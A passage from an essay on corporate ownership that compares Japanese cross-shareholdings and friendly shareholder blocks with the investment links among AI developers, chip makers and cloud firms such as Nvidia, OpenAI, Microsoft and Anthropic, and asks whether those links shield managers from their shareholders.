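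Davis proposes that company law could make "non-human entities" ineligible as owners. Taken literally, this would bar every company and pension fund from owning shares. In 1947 Japan imposed a narrower ban, which stopped non-financial companies from buying shares, but relaxed it after two years.

Cancelling the votes on all reciprocal stakes, however small, would stop Iwai's ring, while a cap on the size of each stake would not. But cancelling those votes would not stop a block of one-way shareholders, who held most of the friendly shares at the average Japanese company in the 1993 survey.

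### Investments among AI developers and chip makers

The nearest thing to a keiretsu in the AI industry is the network of investments among developers, chip makers and cloud companies. It is a good test of whether many investments between companies amount to a block of shareholders friendly to management, but not of AI managers, since people still manage these companies.

Between 2021 and 2025, 55 percent of incoming investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, according to *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026). In 16 percent of the deals between AI firms, the investor and the target were also supplier and customer. Those deals made up 46 percent of the total value, so on average they were about four and a half times as large as the others.

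The bulletin calls an investment relationship circular when a company invests in a business that buys its products. This differs from a reciprocal shareholding. If Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips, the money returns to Nvidia. But OpenAI has bought chips rather than Nvidia shares, so Nvidia's managers gain a customer but no friendly shareholder votes.

Nvidia's investments show how large such one-way stakes have become. By September 2026 it held $99 billion of shares in other companies, fourteen times as much as a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*). About half was in private companies, and many of the companies it invested in buy its chips. In early 2026, its planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI shrank to a $30 billion equity stake (Tech Times, 2026, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*).

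Large investments do not always bring many votes. Siegler writes in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) that the technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are not controlling, and suspects this is only because control would attract unwelcome attention. He adds that Microsoft originally gave OpenAI computing power in exchange for a share of its profits, and Amazon invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can later become shares. A right to profits or an unconverted loan normally carries no shareholder vote.

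The published totals do not show how many stakes are reciprocal or how many votes they carry, so one cannot calculate the share of votes held by friendly shareholders at OpenAI or Anthropic, as one can for NEC. Without those figures, "circular" investment is not evidence that managers are protected from their shareholders.

One-way stakes could still protect managers at the companies that receive the investment. A chip maker with votes in an AI developer has good reason to support managers who buy its chips and to oppose a bidder who would switch to a competitor. Toyota's stake in Koito had a similar effect, although the customer owned shares in the supplier. Microsoft's support for Altman in 2023 is the closest AI example, but Microsoft was defending him against OpenAI's board, not outside shareholders, and relied more on its importance as an investor and supplier than on votes.

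OpenAI and Anthropic have had little need for friendly shareholders so far. A raider cannot buy a private company's shares on the stock exchange, and by the time the Harvard chapter appeared, both companies had given their boards unusual freedom from shareholders. In March 2026 Siegler described both as edging towards listings. If they list with ordinary voting shares, their suppliers' loyalty will matter much more, and a contested vote like the one at Koito in 1990 would test it.
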